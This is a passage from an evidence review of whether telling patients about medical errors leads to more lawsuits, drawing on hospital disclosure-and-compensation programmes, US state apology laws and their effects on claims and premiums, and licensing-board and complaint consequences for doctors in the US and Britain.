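Even the effect on anger is uncertain. Another team sent questionnaires to 1,500 members of a health plan in New England, and 66% replied. The questionnaire had eight versions, which differed in the type of error, how badly it turned out and how much the doctor disclosed. MDedge, a medical news site, reports that full disclosure raised patients' satisfaction and trust but might not make them less keen to sue. Patients who like and trust a doctor can still need compensation for lost earnings. Most respondents (83%) would want money for an injury due to an error, and 13% would want it even if the error had done no harm.

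### Michigan's experience

In July 2001 the University of Michigan Health System changed how it handled malpractice claims. Until then it had usually passed them to defence lawyers. Under the new policy, if it investigated and found an error, it admitted fault and offered compensation. If it found no error, it explained why and fought the claim. By February 2003 it was also looking for injuries before anyone complained, using reports from staff, patients, families and lawyers. Hospitals now call such a policy a communication-and-resolution programme, in which the hospital discloses harm, investigates it and offers compensation where care was substandard.

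Kachalia and colleagues compared claims from July 1995 to July 2001 with claims from February 2003 to September 2007. The rates in the table are monthly averages per 100,000 patient encounters (hospital discharges and outpatient visits).

| | Before | After | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All new claims | 7.03 | 4.52 | 0.64 (0.44 to 0.95) |
| Claims that became lawsuits | 2.13 | 0.75 | 0.35 (0.22 to 0.58) |
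| Other claims | 4.90 | 3.77 | 0.77 (0.52 to 1.14) |

Lawsuits fell by about two-thirds. Other claims fell by less, and that drop could be due to chance. The median time to resolve a claim fell from 1.36 years to 0.95, and liability costs fell by 59% as a share of the health system's revenue.

This is hard to reconcile with a large increase in claims from newly informed patients. If Michigan had told many unsuspecting patients about errors, and even a few per cent of them had wanted money, claims outside court should have gone up. The study would have included these claims, because it counted any request for compensation, even one that began with the hospital's own disclosure. It left out payments of under $5,000 to patients without a lawyer, but there were only 33 of those in twelve years.

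The study had no comparison hospitals, though, and insurers' data show that claims were also falling across Michigan from 2000 to 2007. The state had capped some damages in 1994 and begun to require six months' notice before a lawsuit. Kachalia and colleagues point out that the health system's actuaries had expected its claims rate to stay about level, but the actual rate was more than 25% lower. This suggests that the programme helped, but the actuaries may not have foreseen the statewide decline.

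An older programme, at the Veterans Affairs hospital in Lexington, Kentucky, also looked promising. Nine years after the hospital began to disclose errors and offer compensation, its malpractice payments had dropped from the top quarter of its peer group to the bottom quarter. But federal law governs claims against veterans' hospitals, and most of its patients were veterans, so the result may not apply elsewhere. Unusually high payments also tend to fall somewhat whatever a hospital does.

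### Tennessee and Massachusetts

Michigan employed nearly all of its doctors and insured them through its own company, so it could settle a case without persuading each doctor's insurer. Erlanger Health System in Chattanooga, Tennessee, did not employ its doctors, who bought their own insurance. Erlanger started a programme in 2009, and Florence LeCraw and colleagues evaluated it using data from 2004 to 2015.

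Patient Safety Solutions' *More Support for Communication and Resolution Programs* (2018) describes how Erlanger responded to bad outcomes. Staff had to ask the patients or their families to talk to the risk management department. At the first meeting, staff mainly listened. The hospital then investigated, and between a week and a month later it held a second meeting to explain what it had found. If there had been an error, staff acknowledged it and apologised. If the patient wanted money, staff proposed a third meeting within 90 days of the first contact. Patients could bring lawyers, and lawyers took part in 60% of the events.

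New claims fell from 1.07 to 0.36 per 1,000 admissions, and total liability costs fell from $61,430 to $34,851 per 1,000 admissions. An apology alone resolved 43% of the events in which an error had caused injury. This is some of the best evidence that many patients who learn of an error do not demand money. However, the hospital could address only its own part in the injury unless the physician agreed to participate, so some patients may have heard a full account of the hospital's mistakes but little about the doctor's.

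A press release about the evaluation, PRWeb's *Another Medical Study Confirms* (2018), compares it with Michigan and a programme at the University of Illinois.

| Reduction after the programme began | Tennessee | Illinois | Michigan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 66% | 47% | 56% |
| Total liability costs | 43% | 40% | 59% |
| Time to resolve a claim | 53% | 59% | 30% |

The 56% for Michigan appears to be the fall in lawsuits per year, from 38.7 to 17.0. Michigan's rate of new claims, which is closer to what the other two columns seem to show, fell by only 36%. The Tennessee and Michigan studies each compare a hospital system with its own past, so neither can rule out that claims would have fallen anyway.

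Mello, Kachalia and colleagues (2017) followed 989 events through a programme at two academic medical centres and two community hospitals in Massachusetts from 2013 to 2015 (*Outcomes In Two Massachusetts Hospital Systems Give Reason For Optimism*). Of these events, 91% did not qualify for compensation and only 5% led to a claim or lawsuit. When the hospitals did pay, the median payment was $75,000.

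The 5% figure doesn't show whether telling patients made claims more or less likely, because there is nothing to compare it with. If the hospitals had kept quiet, the figure might have been 2% or 8%. Most of the 989 events did not meet the programme's standard for compensation, so many of these patients had no strong claim to bring. In Stanford Health Policy's *In patient injury cases, revealing facts & offering apology*, Mello also compared the median payment with a national figure of about $225,000. But the national figure is for lawsuits that patients won in 2015, and patients and their lawyers are more likely to go through with a lawsuit when the injury is severe.

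A later study did include comparison hospitals. *Effects Of A Communication-And-Resolution Program On Hospitals’ Malpractice Claims And Costs* (Kachalia, Sands and colleagues, 2018) found that trends in new claims and defence costs improved at some participating hospitals, and that liability trends did not worsen at any. According to Fierce Healthcare, the researchers had claims data from 2006 onwards and compared the years before the programme with 2013 to 2017. New claims fell at the community hospitals and at one of the two academic centres, and stayed flat at five comparison hospitals.

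### The dispute over the Massachusetts figures

LeCraw, Montanera and Mroz (2023), in *Reassessing the Effects of a Communication-and-Resolution Program on Hospitals' Malpractice Claims*, argue that the 2018 study supports neither the improvement nor the reassurance. They favour these programmes, and LeCraw led the Tennessee evaluation, so they had no obvious reason to want this result.

One of LeCraw and colleagues' objections is that the 2018 study credited the programme with the whole improvement in defence costs at one academic centre, because it treated a smaller improvement at the comparison hospitals as no change. After the programme started, the centre's downward trend in costs steepened by 0.131 (standard error 0.056), which is statistically significant. The trend at the comparison hospitals also turned downwards, by 0.058 (standard error 0.030), which narrowly missed significance.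 The right test is whether these two changes differ from each other. The difference is 0.073 (standard error 0.064), and a gap at least that large would turn up by chance about one time in four. None of the six outcomes that LeCraw and colleagues tested this way showed a significant difference.

They also argue that the comparison hospitals were a poor match, because their payments and total costs were already moving differently before the programme began.

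Their other main objection matters more for whether disclosure prompts claims. Claims and defence costs jumped at the same academic centre as soon as the programme began, but not at the comparison hospitals. LeCraw and colleagues estimate that compensation costs immediately tripled relative to the comparison hospitals and stayed at least twice as high as they would otherwise have been for the rest of the study. Looking only at whether the trend slopes down afterwards would miss this initial jump.

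Studdert's model would predict a jump like this, because disclosure would alert patients to claims they had not known about. But the hospital may also have paid sooner for injuries that would have led to claims a year or two later, in which case some of the increase would be temporary. The estimate is also shaky, because LeCraw and colleagues did not have the original data. They worked from published tables and had to make what they call "informed guesses" about the margins of error.

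Four of the original researchers rejected the critique. Yitshak-Sade, Kachalia and colleagues (2023), in *Reply to LeCraw, Montanera, and Mroz on Hospitals’ Malpractice Claims and Costs*, say the alternative method does not suit their questions and produces inaccurate output. LeCraw and colleagues answered in *A Rejoinder on the Effects of a Communication-and-Resolution Program* that the original researchers now say they never intended a causal analysis, and complained that a data agreement prevents outsiders from checking the results.

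If the 2018 study was not a causal analysis, it can't show that the programme reduced claims or that it did no harm. The early jump therefore remains unexplained, and only someone with access to the data could determine whether it was real.

### What else the programmes changed

Besides telling patients about errors, these hospitals all investigated what had happened, offered money and tried to prevent the same error from happening again. Each of these changes could reduce lawsuits even without disclosure. Better safety means fewer injured patients, and a patient who already has a fair offer has less reason to sue. Michigan also refused to settle weak claims just to get rid of them, which may have discouraged some lawyers from bringing them.

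Lawsuits could fall even if disclosure led more patients to want compensation. Suppose a hospital injures 1,000 patients a year and says nothing, and 20 of them sue. It then starts telling all 1,000, and 60 ask for compensation. The hospital makes 50 of them an offer they accept, and the other 10 sue. Lawsuits have halved, although three times as many patients asked for compensation. If the hospital disclosed the errors but offered nothing, its doctors could face up to 60 lawsuits instead of 10.

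Kachalia and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not apply to providers that disclose errors without offering compensation. They also mention that the Michigan health system generally settled cases in its own name, so individual doctors rarely ended up in the National Practitioner Data Bank. A doctor who would be listed there after a settlement has more to lose by telling a patient about an error.

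The hospitals also chose to take part. A hospital is more likely to volunteer if its leaders already want to be open, its insurer is cooperative and it has capable staff to run the investigations. Early adopters reported a fairly smooth start, but other organisations have struggled (Mello, Roche and colleagues, 2020, *Ensuring successful implementation of communication-and-resolution programmes*). An average hospital that copied the policy might therefore get worse results than Michigan did.

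Reviews that pool the evaluations don't solve these problems. *Patient characteristics of, and remedial interventions for, complaints and medico-legal claims*, a 2024 review, found five relevant studies, of which three reported fewer claims and one reported no clear effect on claims. The review also counts apology laws as the same type of intervention, although these laws don't require hospitals to tell patients anything. Benjamin and Gallagher (2026) make a more cautious case for the programmes in *Responding to harm with compassion, accountability, and transparency*. They write that published experience shows hospitals can adopt this approach without claims and costs getting dramatically worse, and sometimes with a significant improvement.

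That seems about right for hospitals that investigate errors and compensate patients for them. This evidence gives a doctor in such a hospital little reason to expect more lawsuits after telling a patient. It is much less relevant to a doctor whose hospital will not investigate and offer compensation. Studdert's model is probably a better guide for that doctor, and it suggests that disclosure raises the risk of a lawsuit, by an amount that nobody has measured well.

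### How often patients learned of errors

The lack of new claims may also be because the hospitals did not tell many more patients about errors than before. Checking this would require knowing how many patients suffered an error and how many of them were told about it, before and after the programme. None of the evaluations gives those figures.

In the Michigan study, Kachalia and colleagues tried to count the lawsuits that resulted from disclosure but could not do so reliably. They also found that the hospital paid fewer patients after the change, 31.7 a year compared with 53.2 before. They accept that this drop may raise doubts about whether staff disclosed every error, but other possible explanations they give include fewer injuries and patients being satisfied with honesty and an apology.

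Incident reports from Michigan's staff to the hospital rose from 2,660 in the 2001 financial year to 15,650 in 2008, even though a report could now lead to a conversation with the patient. This is some evidence that the programme did not frighten staff into silence. But reports had already risen from 360 to 2,622 between 1998 and 2000, before the programme existed, and nobody counted how many reports led to disclosure.

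The Massachusetts study from 2017 came closest. Healio (2017) reports that the researchers checked whether the hospitals followed the programme's protocol and found that on the whole they did. The protocol includes communicating with the patient, so this is evidence about disclosure. But it covers only the events that staff entered into the programme, so an error that a doctor never mentioned to anyone would not count against the hospital. The study also did not measure how often the same hospitals had told patients about errors before 2013.

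Later programmes have not filled the gap. In *Measuring how healthcare organizations respond after patients experience harm* (2025), Sokol-Hessner, Adams and colleagues write that many organisations do not routinely measure their programmes, and say they know of none that does so comprehensively. Their list of possible measures includes the percentage of patients or families who hear from the hospital soon after the harm, and again after it has reviewed the case. According to Benjamin and Gallagher, the US government's health insurance agency recently began requiring hospitals to state whether they have such a programme and whether they track it with standard measures. A hospital could truthfully answer yes to both without reporting what share of its harmed patients it had told.

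Sokol-Hessner and colleagues think the main obstacle to tracking these measures is the work involved, since most hospitals that do so use spreadsheets alongside their regular safety software. Some organisations also fear that if they count the patients they have harmed, plaintiffs' lawyers will try to obtain the numbers.

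## US state apology laws and their effects

An apology law covers every clinician in a state, whereas a communication-and-resolution programme reaches only the patients of hospitals that choose to run one. States passed their laws in different years, so researchers can compare trends in states with and without a law. The main studies have done this for malpractice claims, payments, insurance premiums and heart attack treatment, but none recorded what doctors told their patients.

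### What the laws keep from the jury

In a US malpractice trial, the patient's lawyer can normally use the doctor's own words as evidence of fault, and even expressions of sympathy can be used this way. Arkansas has no apology law. Jason Hendren, a lawyer there, defended a doctor who had told a family "this is the worst day of my life" after an unexpected surgical complication. According to *Evidence Shows Apology Laws Are Largely Ineffective* (2022), that remark became the main argument against the doctor. The jury found unanimously for the defence, but Hendren says the experience left the doctor wary of talking to patients.

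An apology law changes the rules of evidence so that the jury does not hear certain expressions of sympathy or fault. McMichael (2018), in *The Failure of "Sorry"*, uses Virginia and Georgia as examples of partial and full laws. Virginia's partial law excludes expressions of sympathy and condolence, and apologies that go with them, but explicitly leaves statements of fault admissible. Georgia's full law excludes the same expressions and also admissions of a mistake or error.

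If a clinician says, "I am sorry, I gave you the wrong dose", a jury in Georgia would hear none of this. A jury in Virginia would not hear "I am sorry", but it could hear "I gave you the wrong dose", which is the part that helps the patient's case. Hendren gives a similar example of a surgeon in a partial-law state who apologises for operating on the wrong knee, where the court would exclude the apology but admit the statement about the knee.

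Partial apology laws protect expressions of sympathy but not disclosures of error. In *The Role of Apology Laws in Medical Malpractice*, Ross and Newman (2021) think this is probably why the laws have not reduced malpractice rates.

Most state apology laws are partial, meaning they protect expressions of sympathy but not admissions of fault. Massachusetts passed the first partial law in 1986, Texas followed in 1999, and Colorado passed the first full law, which also protects admissions of fault, in 2003. KevinMD (2026), a medical blog, cites a National Conference of State Legislatures count of 39 states with a law, plus the District of Columbia and Guam. McMichael, who treats the District as a state, counts 35 partial laws passed and five full ones, in Arizona, Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia and South Carolina. Ohio's highest court has since interpreted that state's law as a full one too,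 so about six states now protect admissions of fault and about 33 protect only sympathy.

These numbers are approximate because the wording of the laws is often unclear. Ho and Liu mention one article that counts eight full laws and another that counts five.

### How Ohio's Supreme Court read its law

Ohio's law dates from 2004 and covers statements "expressing apology, sympathy, commiseration, condolence, compassion, or a general sense of benevolence". Connecticut's law has almost the same list but adds "fault" after "apology", so Ho and Liu classed Connecticut's law as full and Ohio's as partial. But people often admit fault when they apologise, and two Ohio appeals courts disagreed about whether "apology" covered such admissions.

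The case that settled the question, *Stewart v. Vivian*, began in 2010, when a patient on a hospital's psychiatric unit attempted suicide and later died. Her psychiatrist, Rodney Vivian, had spoken briefly to her family in intensive care. When her husband sued, Vivian asked the trial court to keep that conversation from the jury. The court could not reconcile the witnesses' accounts of it, and Court News Ohio's *Admissions of Fault when Coupled with Apologies Cannot Be Used in Lawsuits* reports that the court believed Vivian could not remember what he had said. The court called his words an "attempt at commiseration" and excluded them. The jury found that he had not been negligent.

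In September 2017 the state's Supreme Court upheld that decision. All seven justices agreed that the law covers admissions of fault. In Justia's *Stewart v. Vivian* (2017), the court defines an apology as a statement that expresses regret for an unanticipated outcome and "may include an acknowledgment" that care fell below the standard. The justices split five to two over whether Vivian had apologised. Chief Justice O'Connor thought Vivian had essentially asked the family what happened and said he did not know how it could have happened, and she considered neither an apology.

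An Ohio jury would now hear neither half of the sentence about the wrong dose. It might still hear "You received twice the dose we ordered", because that sentence lacks the expression of regret that the court's definition requires. A clinician who discloses an error factually, without expressing regret, could therefore have less protection than one who says sorry first.

For thirteen years, Ohio had an apology law that appeals judges interpreted in opposite ways. Doctors could hardly have known, before speaking with a patient's family, which interpretation would prevail.

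### What the laws leave alone

A patient can still sue in any state with an apology law. The law removes one piece of evidence, but the patient's lawyer can still obtain the chart, question the staff under oath and hire an expert. In a Vanderbilt University article (2017), a researcher who studied these laws notes that a patient who learns of a mistake from an apology can then find separate proof of it.

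The apology laws of Ohio and Connecticut apply only to civil actions by the patient and to related arbitration. They do not prevent a licensing body from acting on what a doctor has admitted. Excluding an apology from court also does not keep a settlement out of the National Practitioner Data Bank.

An apology law can work against the doctor. Roger Harris, a defence lawyer in Atlanta, says patients' lawyers have used Georgia's law to stop doctors from expressing regret on the witness stand. The doctor may be seeing the family for the first time since the death or injury, and has to testify without saying "I'm sorry this happened". Harris fears that jurors will think the doctor is cold.

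### More lawsuits against doctors who do not operate

States justified these laws mainly as a way to reduce lawsuits and encourage settlements, and researchers have mostly tested whether they do. The most detailed test is McMichael and Van Horn's 2019 study with Kip Viscusi of Vanderbilt Law School. A national malpractice insurer gave them its records for 2004 to 2011, which covered about 90% of the US physicians in one specialty. Confidentiality prevents them from naming the insurer or the specialty.

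Some doctors in this specialty perform surgery, while others only see patients in an office. Newswise, which carried Vanderbilt's press release, puts the number of doctors at about 9,000. *Study: Apology Laws Don't Reduce Malpractice Claims*, an article about an earlier version of the research, reports that there were 3,517 claims and that three-quarters of the doctors were surgeons.

Unlike public data, the insurer's records include claims that ended without any payment, which make up more than half of the total, and distinguish lawsuits from claims that ended before anyone sued. The period is also useful to study because many states passed apology laws during it. In a 2016 draft, McMichael and Van Horn count 13 states with these laws by 2004 and another 24 that passed one between then and 2011. The researchers could compare how claims changed in a state after it passed a law with how they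 changed in other states over the same years. This comparison accounts for lasting differences between states and for national trends, but not for other changes in a state at about the same time as its law.

McMichael and Van Horn found that apology laws had no substantial effect on surgeons' chance of facing a claim or on the average payment. The total number of claims against other doctors did not change much, but more of them were lawsuits. An apology law raised a non-surgeon's chance of facing a lawsuit to almost one and a half times the national average. Average payments for non-surgeons more than doubled, according to Newswise.

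Newswise also says that claims against non-surgeons were 46% more likely to result in a lawsuit. This is probably a loose description of the same finding. About two-thirds of all claims in the data became lawsuits. If the share for non-surgeons was similar to begin with, a 46% increase would mean nearly every claim against them became a lawsuit. The figure makes more sense as an increase in the doctor's chance of facing a lawsuit in a given year.

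The finding on lawsuits is better supported than the finding on payments. The 2016 draft also found more lawsuits against non-surgeons, but it reported that full laws lowered the average payment by $65,000, mainly because more claims ended without payment. The published study focuses on partial laws, which may explain the difference in payment results.

### What an apology tells the patient

McMichael and Van Horn attribute the gap between surgeons and other doctors to what their patients already know. A patient with a sponge left inside them knows that the surgeon made a mistake, so they learn nothing new from an apology. But when an illness gets worse over months of office visits, the patient may not know whether the doctor overlooked a symptom or they were unlucky. An apology then gives the patient reason to suspect an error and look for evidence that a court will accept.

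If apologies had alerted many patients who suspected nothing, claims against non-surgeons should have risen, but they did not. The results fit better with apologies mainly affecting patients who were already suspicious. Interviewed by Commins (2019) in *Apology Not Accepted*, McMichael describes such a patient, who takes the apology as confirmation, collects better evidence, refuses a low offer and stays in the case longer. That would turn claims into lawsuits and raise payments without adding claimants.

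The weakness of partial laws might also explain the result. A doctor who has heard that the state "protects apologies" may feel safe saying "I gave you the wrong dose", even though a jury can hear those words. A partial law would then encourage doctors to provide evidence against themselves, while a full law might not.

Some apologies may lead to lawsuits by making patients angrier. Lee Taft, a critic of apology laws whom McMichael cites, argues that an apology has moral value because the person who makes it accepts the consequences. If patients know that the law has removed the legal consequences, they may see the apology as a tactic.

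### Ho and Liu's more favourable results

Ho and Liu had studied the same laws eight years earlier and reached a more hopeful conclusion. They used 225,319 payments from the National Practitioner Data Bank, covering all specialties and incidents from 1991 onwards. Their first result seemed unfavorable, because the number of paid claims rose by 14–15% and total payments by 20–27% in states that passed an apology law.

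Ho and Liu argue that most of this increase appears only because claims settled faster. The Data Bank records a claim only after it is paid, and the average claim took almost four years to resolve. For example, 100 errors made in 2006 might eventually lead to payments. If 40 of those claims have been paid by 2009 without an apology law, and 50 with one, the law appears to have raised the number of claims by a quarter, although the final total is 100 either way.

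To check this, they compared four states that had passed laws early with states that had never passed one, and looked at how the effect varied with the age of the incidents. If the laws only sped up settlement, the apparent increase should be largest for recent incidents and disappear for old ones, because nearly all the old cases would have closed. They found roughly this pattern, and the effect was zero or possibly negative for incidents from before 2001.

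However, that estimate rests on very little experience with the laws. Massachusetts had its law before the data began, so it offers no before-and-after comparison. The other three states passed theirs between 1999 and 2001, so few of the oldest incidents happened under a new law.

The results by injury severity are more convincing. The number of claims for insignificant injuries fell by about 17–18%, and the data on these claims should be nearly complete because they usually close quickly. Claims for death or major permanent injury became 19% more likely to be resolved in any given year, and payments for them fell by $55,000 to $73,000.

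McMichael also summarises a second study by Ho and Liu, which found that payments fell more for failure to diagnose than for most other allegations. This finding is hard to reconcile with the explanation based on what patients know. Patients may not recognise a missed diagnosis without being told, so by that reasoning an apology for one should have raised payments.

### Insurance premiums

A later study, *Insuring Apologies* (McMichael, 2021), examined doctors' malpractice insurance premiums, which should reflect all the costs an insurer expects, including the cost of defending claims that end without payment. Over nineteen years of data, apology laws raised premiums by 10–16% in the three specialties studied. General surgeons paid about $5,000 more a year, internists $1,700 and obstetricians $7,200.

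Ho and Liu also checked premiums for internal medicine, obstetrics and surgery, and found almost no significant effects. But their premium data stopped in 2005, and at least nineteen states passed their laws in 2005 or 2006. They also warn that regulation makes premiums slow to change.

| Study | What it counts | Doctors | Result after an apology law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Liu | Paid claims only | All specialties | More paid claims at first; serious cases resolved faster and for less |
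| McMichael and Van Horn | All claims, paid or not | One unnamed specialty | Little change for surgeons; more lawsuits and larger payments for others |
| McMichael | Insurance premiums | Three specialties | Premiums 10–16% higher |

Some of the disagreement comes from differences in what the studies measured. Ho and Liu's data leave out lawsuits that the doctor wins, though these still cost the insurer money and cause the doctor months of worry. An apology law could therefore lead to more lawsuits and fewer payments at the same time.

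Other differences are harder to explain. General surgeons' premiums rose, although the 2019 study found no substantial effect for surgeons. Obstetricians' premiums also rose, although Ho and Liu's second study found that payments for obstetric injuries fell by $125,000 per claim. The evidence that apology laws reduce lawsuits is weak. The evidence that they increase lawsuits is somewhat better, but McMichael wrote or co-wrote all of it, and nobody has tested the 2019 result in a second specialty with equally complete records.

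### Whether doctors apologised more

For an apology law to work as its supporters intend, doctors have to know about it, trust it, and tell patients something they would otherwise have kept back. Patients then have to respond by suing less often or settling sooner. These studies record whether a state had a law and what happened to claims or premiums, but not what doctors and patients said to each other.

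Ho and Liu assumed that the laws produced more apologies. They knew of no comprehensive dataset of malpractice cases that recorded whether the doctor had apologised. McMichael and Van Horn made the same assumption, and the insurer's records did not show whether doctors had apologised either. McMichael later raised the possibility that the laws have no effect because they do not lead doctors to apologise.

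The number of claims is a poor substitute for the missing measure. The table uses invented figures for 1,000 patients harmed by errors. Doctors tell 300 of them about the error before an apology law and 600 after it, and 5% of the patients who are never told make a claim.

| Share of told patients who claim | Claims before the law | Claims after the law |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 44 | 38 |
| 5% | 50 | 50 |
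| 8% | 59 | 68 |

The law doubles disclosure in every row. A researcher who saw only the claims would call the law a modest success in the first row, useless in the second and harmful in the third. The finding that apology laws made little difference for surgeons is therefore consistent with either no change or a large change in what surgeons said.

Apology laws could also change claims and payments even if doctors apologised no more often. Some doctors apologised before the laws existed. Once a law kept such apologies out of court, their patients had weaker cases and might have accepted less money, which could account for the lower payments that Ho and Liu found. A patient who can no longer use the apology as evidence might also have to sue to question the doctor under oath, which would add to the lawsuits in the 2019 study.

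However, if McMichael and Van Horn are right about the cause of those lawsuits, their study supports the claim that doctors tell patients more when the penalty falls. On their account, non-surgeons faced more lawsuits because more of them had told patients something they did not know or had only suspected. A legislature that wanted fewer lawsuits would consider this a failure, but it would be an improvement for patients, since some would have learned of an error and received compensation they would otherwise have missed.

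### Whether doctors know and trust the laws

Apology laws can reassure only doctors who know about them. Harris, a defence lawyer, believes that clinicians facing a distressed family are not thinking about the statute, and says that in Georgia hardly anyone mentions it except patients' lawyers. This is one lawyer's impression, not a survey, but Georgia has one of the strongest apology laws in the country. If doctors there pay it little attention, a partial law elsewhere is unlikely to change many conversations with patients.

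Doctors who do know the law may still get advice to keep quiet. McMichael recommends that they apologise only if a hospital disclosure programme has trained them, whether or not their state has an apology law. He thinks the laws help mainly by making hospitals more willing to set up such programmes. A risk manager who follows his recommendation would tell an untrained doctor to express no regret, so the 2019 findings could make some doctors more guarded.

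McMichael's study of heart attack patients gives some indirect evidence about whether apology laws made doctors less afraid of being sued. Doctors who fear lawsuits sometimes practice defensive medicine, ordering tests or procedures mainly to protect themselves, and they should have done less of this if the laws had reassured them. McMichael examined more than 1.6 million hospital stays between 1999 and 2011, about a quarter of all US heart attacks in those years. The laws did not change the types of treatment patients received. Patients stayed in hospital longer after a law passed, and there was some evidence that their risk of death rose.

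Caps on damages for pain and suffering, by contrast, reduced the use of the more intensive treatments in the same population of patients. This suggests that doctors respond when a reform makes lawsuits much less costly, and that apology laws did not do enough to produce the same response. The comparison is indirect, because a cardiologist choosing a treatment is not deciding whether to admit an error, and longer stays can have many causes besides fear.

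### Whether such thin protection can test the fear explanation

The hypothetical clinician described earlier, who weighs only personal penalties, had an expected loss of 3 from silence and 6 from disclosure. A partial apology law leaves the expected loss from disclosure at 6, because a statement that the dose was wrong is still admissible. The law makes it safer to say "I'm so sorry you've been through this," but the patient learns nothing about the error from that sentence.

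A full apology law lowers the cost of a claim after disclosure, but probably not by much, because the jury can still see a chart that records 20 mg instead of 10, even though it won't hear the admission. The cost would have to fall by half for disclosure to be as safe as silence. The law also doesn't lower the chance of a claim, which may matter more than the trial's outcome to a doctor who mainly dreads the months with lawyers.

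So if disclosure did not increase after an apology law, this would be only weak evidence against the fear explanation. An increase would be more informative, because it would mean that even slight protection had led some doctors to disclose errors.

Ohio would be a good place to study whether apology laws affect how often clinicians tell patients about errors. A 2017 ruling settled for every hospital on the same day that the state's law covers admissions of fault. Some hospitals may have kept records of each error and whether anyone told the patient. Researchers could compare those records from before and after the ruling with records from Indiana or West Virginia, which have partial laws. They would also need to ask the doctors whether they had heard of the ruling.

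## Licensing bodies, complaints and duties of candour

Apology laws do not bind licensing boards. Many clinicians may fear a board more than a lawsuit, because insurance pays malpractice damages but cannot restore a lost licence, clear a disciplinary record or shorten a year-long investigation.

### How an admitted error reaches a US licensing board

Telling a patient about an error does not in itself put anything on a doctor's record. That depends on what other people do next.

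The patient can complain to the state medical board without hiring a lawyer or asking for money, and the hospital can restrict the doctor's privileges (the right to treat patients there). In its guidance, the National Practitioner Data Bank instructs hospitals to report even doctors who give up their privileges, including by resigning, while under investigation for possible incompetence or in return for the hospital not investigating.

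A malpractice payment can also bring an error to the licensing board. An insurer must report a payment for a named doctor to both the National Practitioner Data Bank (NPDB) and the licensing board of the state where the care took place (Lockett-Amaechi and Taylor, 2025, *The National Practitioner Data Bank Medical Malpractice Payment Reporting (MMPR)*). State boards also report certain licensing actions to the NPDB, according to its guidance, so one error can produce two entries. Entries are permanent unless the organisation that filed them changes or removes them (NPDB, *Reporting to the NPDB*). Hospitals and other authorised users searched the database 14.9 million times in 2024.

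A payment goes on a doctor's record only if the patient demanded money in writing, both the demand and the settlement identify the doctor, and someone else paid on the doctor's behalf. There is no minimum amount. The table applies these rules to the case of a patient who has just learned of an error.

| What happens after the disclosure | Data Bank report on the doctor? |
|---|---|
| The patient asks for nothing | No |
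| The hospital cancels the patient's debt | No |
| The hospital offers money before the patient asks in writing | No |
| The patient asks by phone and the insurer pays | No |
| The patient asks by letter and the insurer pays for the named doctor | Yes |
| The same, but the settlement is confidential | Yes |
| The doctor pays out of personal funds | No |
| The payment is solely for the hospital's benefit | No |

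The third row matters most for hospitals that disclose errors and offer compensation. Relias Media's *Written demand for payment is determining factor* describes a federal ruling, prompted by new schemes in Massachusetts and Oregon, that an offer initiated by the provider need not be reported if the patient has made no written demand. Once the patient makes one, the hospital's programme does not exempt the doctor from being reported.

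Many doctors try to keep malpractice settlements out of the National Practitioner Data Bank by settling in the name of their practice, according to the law firm Frier Levitt. Another law firm, HeplerBroom, warns in *Medical Malpractice Payments for Individual Practitioners* that doctors may still have to tell licensing boards, insurers or employers about settlements that don't appear there.

So a doctor can disclose an error and end up with no record at all. But when the doctor decides whether to mention the 20 mg dose, nobody knows whether the patient will accept an offer, write a letter or complain to the board.

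### Complaints against British doctors

English hospital doctors have much less to lose from a lawsuit than American ones, so England is a good place to look for the effect of professional penalties. Until 1990, patients had to name the individual hospital doctor in a negligence suit. Elliott (2016) explains in *To Blame or Not to Blame?* that the health authorities took over responsibility for such claims that year.

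Elliott, who has been a medical director, still describes a deep fear of blame. He says staff under investigation worry about their jobs and promotion, and some hospitals suspend people early in case they turn out to be at fault. He also quotes an estimate from a 2001 American report that voluntary reporting typically picks up fewer than 5% of errors. That figure covers reports made inside hospitals, and staff may skip a report because they are busy rather than afraid.

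Bourne, Wynants and colleagues (2015) conducted the largest survey of how complaints affect British doctors, reported in *The impact of complaints procedures on the welfare, health and clinical practise*. They invited 95,636 members of the British Medical Association, but only 11.4% responded and 7,926 (8.3%) completed it. The survey mainly measured distress and defensive practice.

| | No complaint | Complaint in the past six months or ongoing | Recent or ongoing referral to the General Medical Council |
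|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to severe depression | 9.5% | 16.9% | 26.3% |
| Moderate to severe anxiety | 7.3% | 15.0% | 22.3% |
| Thoughts of self-harm | 4.7% | 9.7% | 15.3% |

The General Medical Council licenses British doctors and can have them suspended or struck off. Bourne and colleagues note that the Council closes most referrals early or takes no action, so for most referred doctors the penalty is the investigation itself. In their survey, 38% of doctors who had faced a complaint of any kind felt bullied during the investigation. The survey can't establish that complaints cause depression, since depressed doctors may also receive more complaints.

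Most of the doctors admitted to "hedging", which includes ordering unnecessary tests and referrals. The rate was 89% among those with a recent complaint and 82% among those who had never had one. Watching a colleague go through a complaint may be nearly as frightening as facing one, or doctors may hedge for other reasons and blame complaints when prompted by a questionnaire.

The low response rate matters a great deal because the 6,665 doctors who reported hedging are 84% of those who finished the survey but only 7% of those invited. The true figure could be anywhere from 7%, if none of the doctors who didn't finish the survey hedged, to 99%, if all of them did. A smaller survey suggests that 84% is roughly right. Ortashi, Virdee and colleagues (2013), in *The practice of defensive medicine among hospital doctors in the United Kingdom*, got replies from 204 of 300 doctors at three hospitals,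 and 78% reported some form of defensive medicine.

Bourne and colleagues report no result on whether doctors told patients about errors. Defensive doctors might hide their mistakes, but they might also record everything carefully and tell the patient. The survey is good evidence that clinicians have reason to fear professional penalties, but it provides very little evidence on whether that fear keeps them silent.

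Research on other professions has the same problem. *The impact of a formal complaint on Dutch dentists’ professional practice* (Bruers, van Dam and colleagues, 2016) reports a survey of dentists who had been through a complaints procedure, of whom 43% took part. About half of the participants said the experience had seriously influenced their attitude towards colleagues and patients, which could mean either more candour or less.

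### Few surveys ask about licences

Researchers have very rarely surveyed clinicians about whether fear for their licence has stopped them from telling a patient about an error. Iezzoni's American survey and the comparison of American and Canadian doctors included questions about lawsuits rather than licences. The closest evidence comes from the interview studies that Sattar and colleagues combined, in which professionals mentioned fear of discipline or of losing their job, though these fears mostly concern employers rather than licensing bodies.

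This gap also weakens the lawsuit surveys, because a doctor who fears both the court and the medical board may tick "fear of lawsuits" when the questionnaire offers no other option for legal trouble. Researchers could also study rule changes, such as New Zealand's 2005 decision to stop reporting findings of error to its Medical Council, or Sweden's change to its disciplinary penalties.

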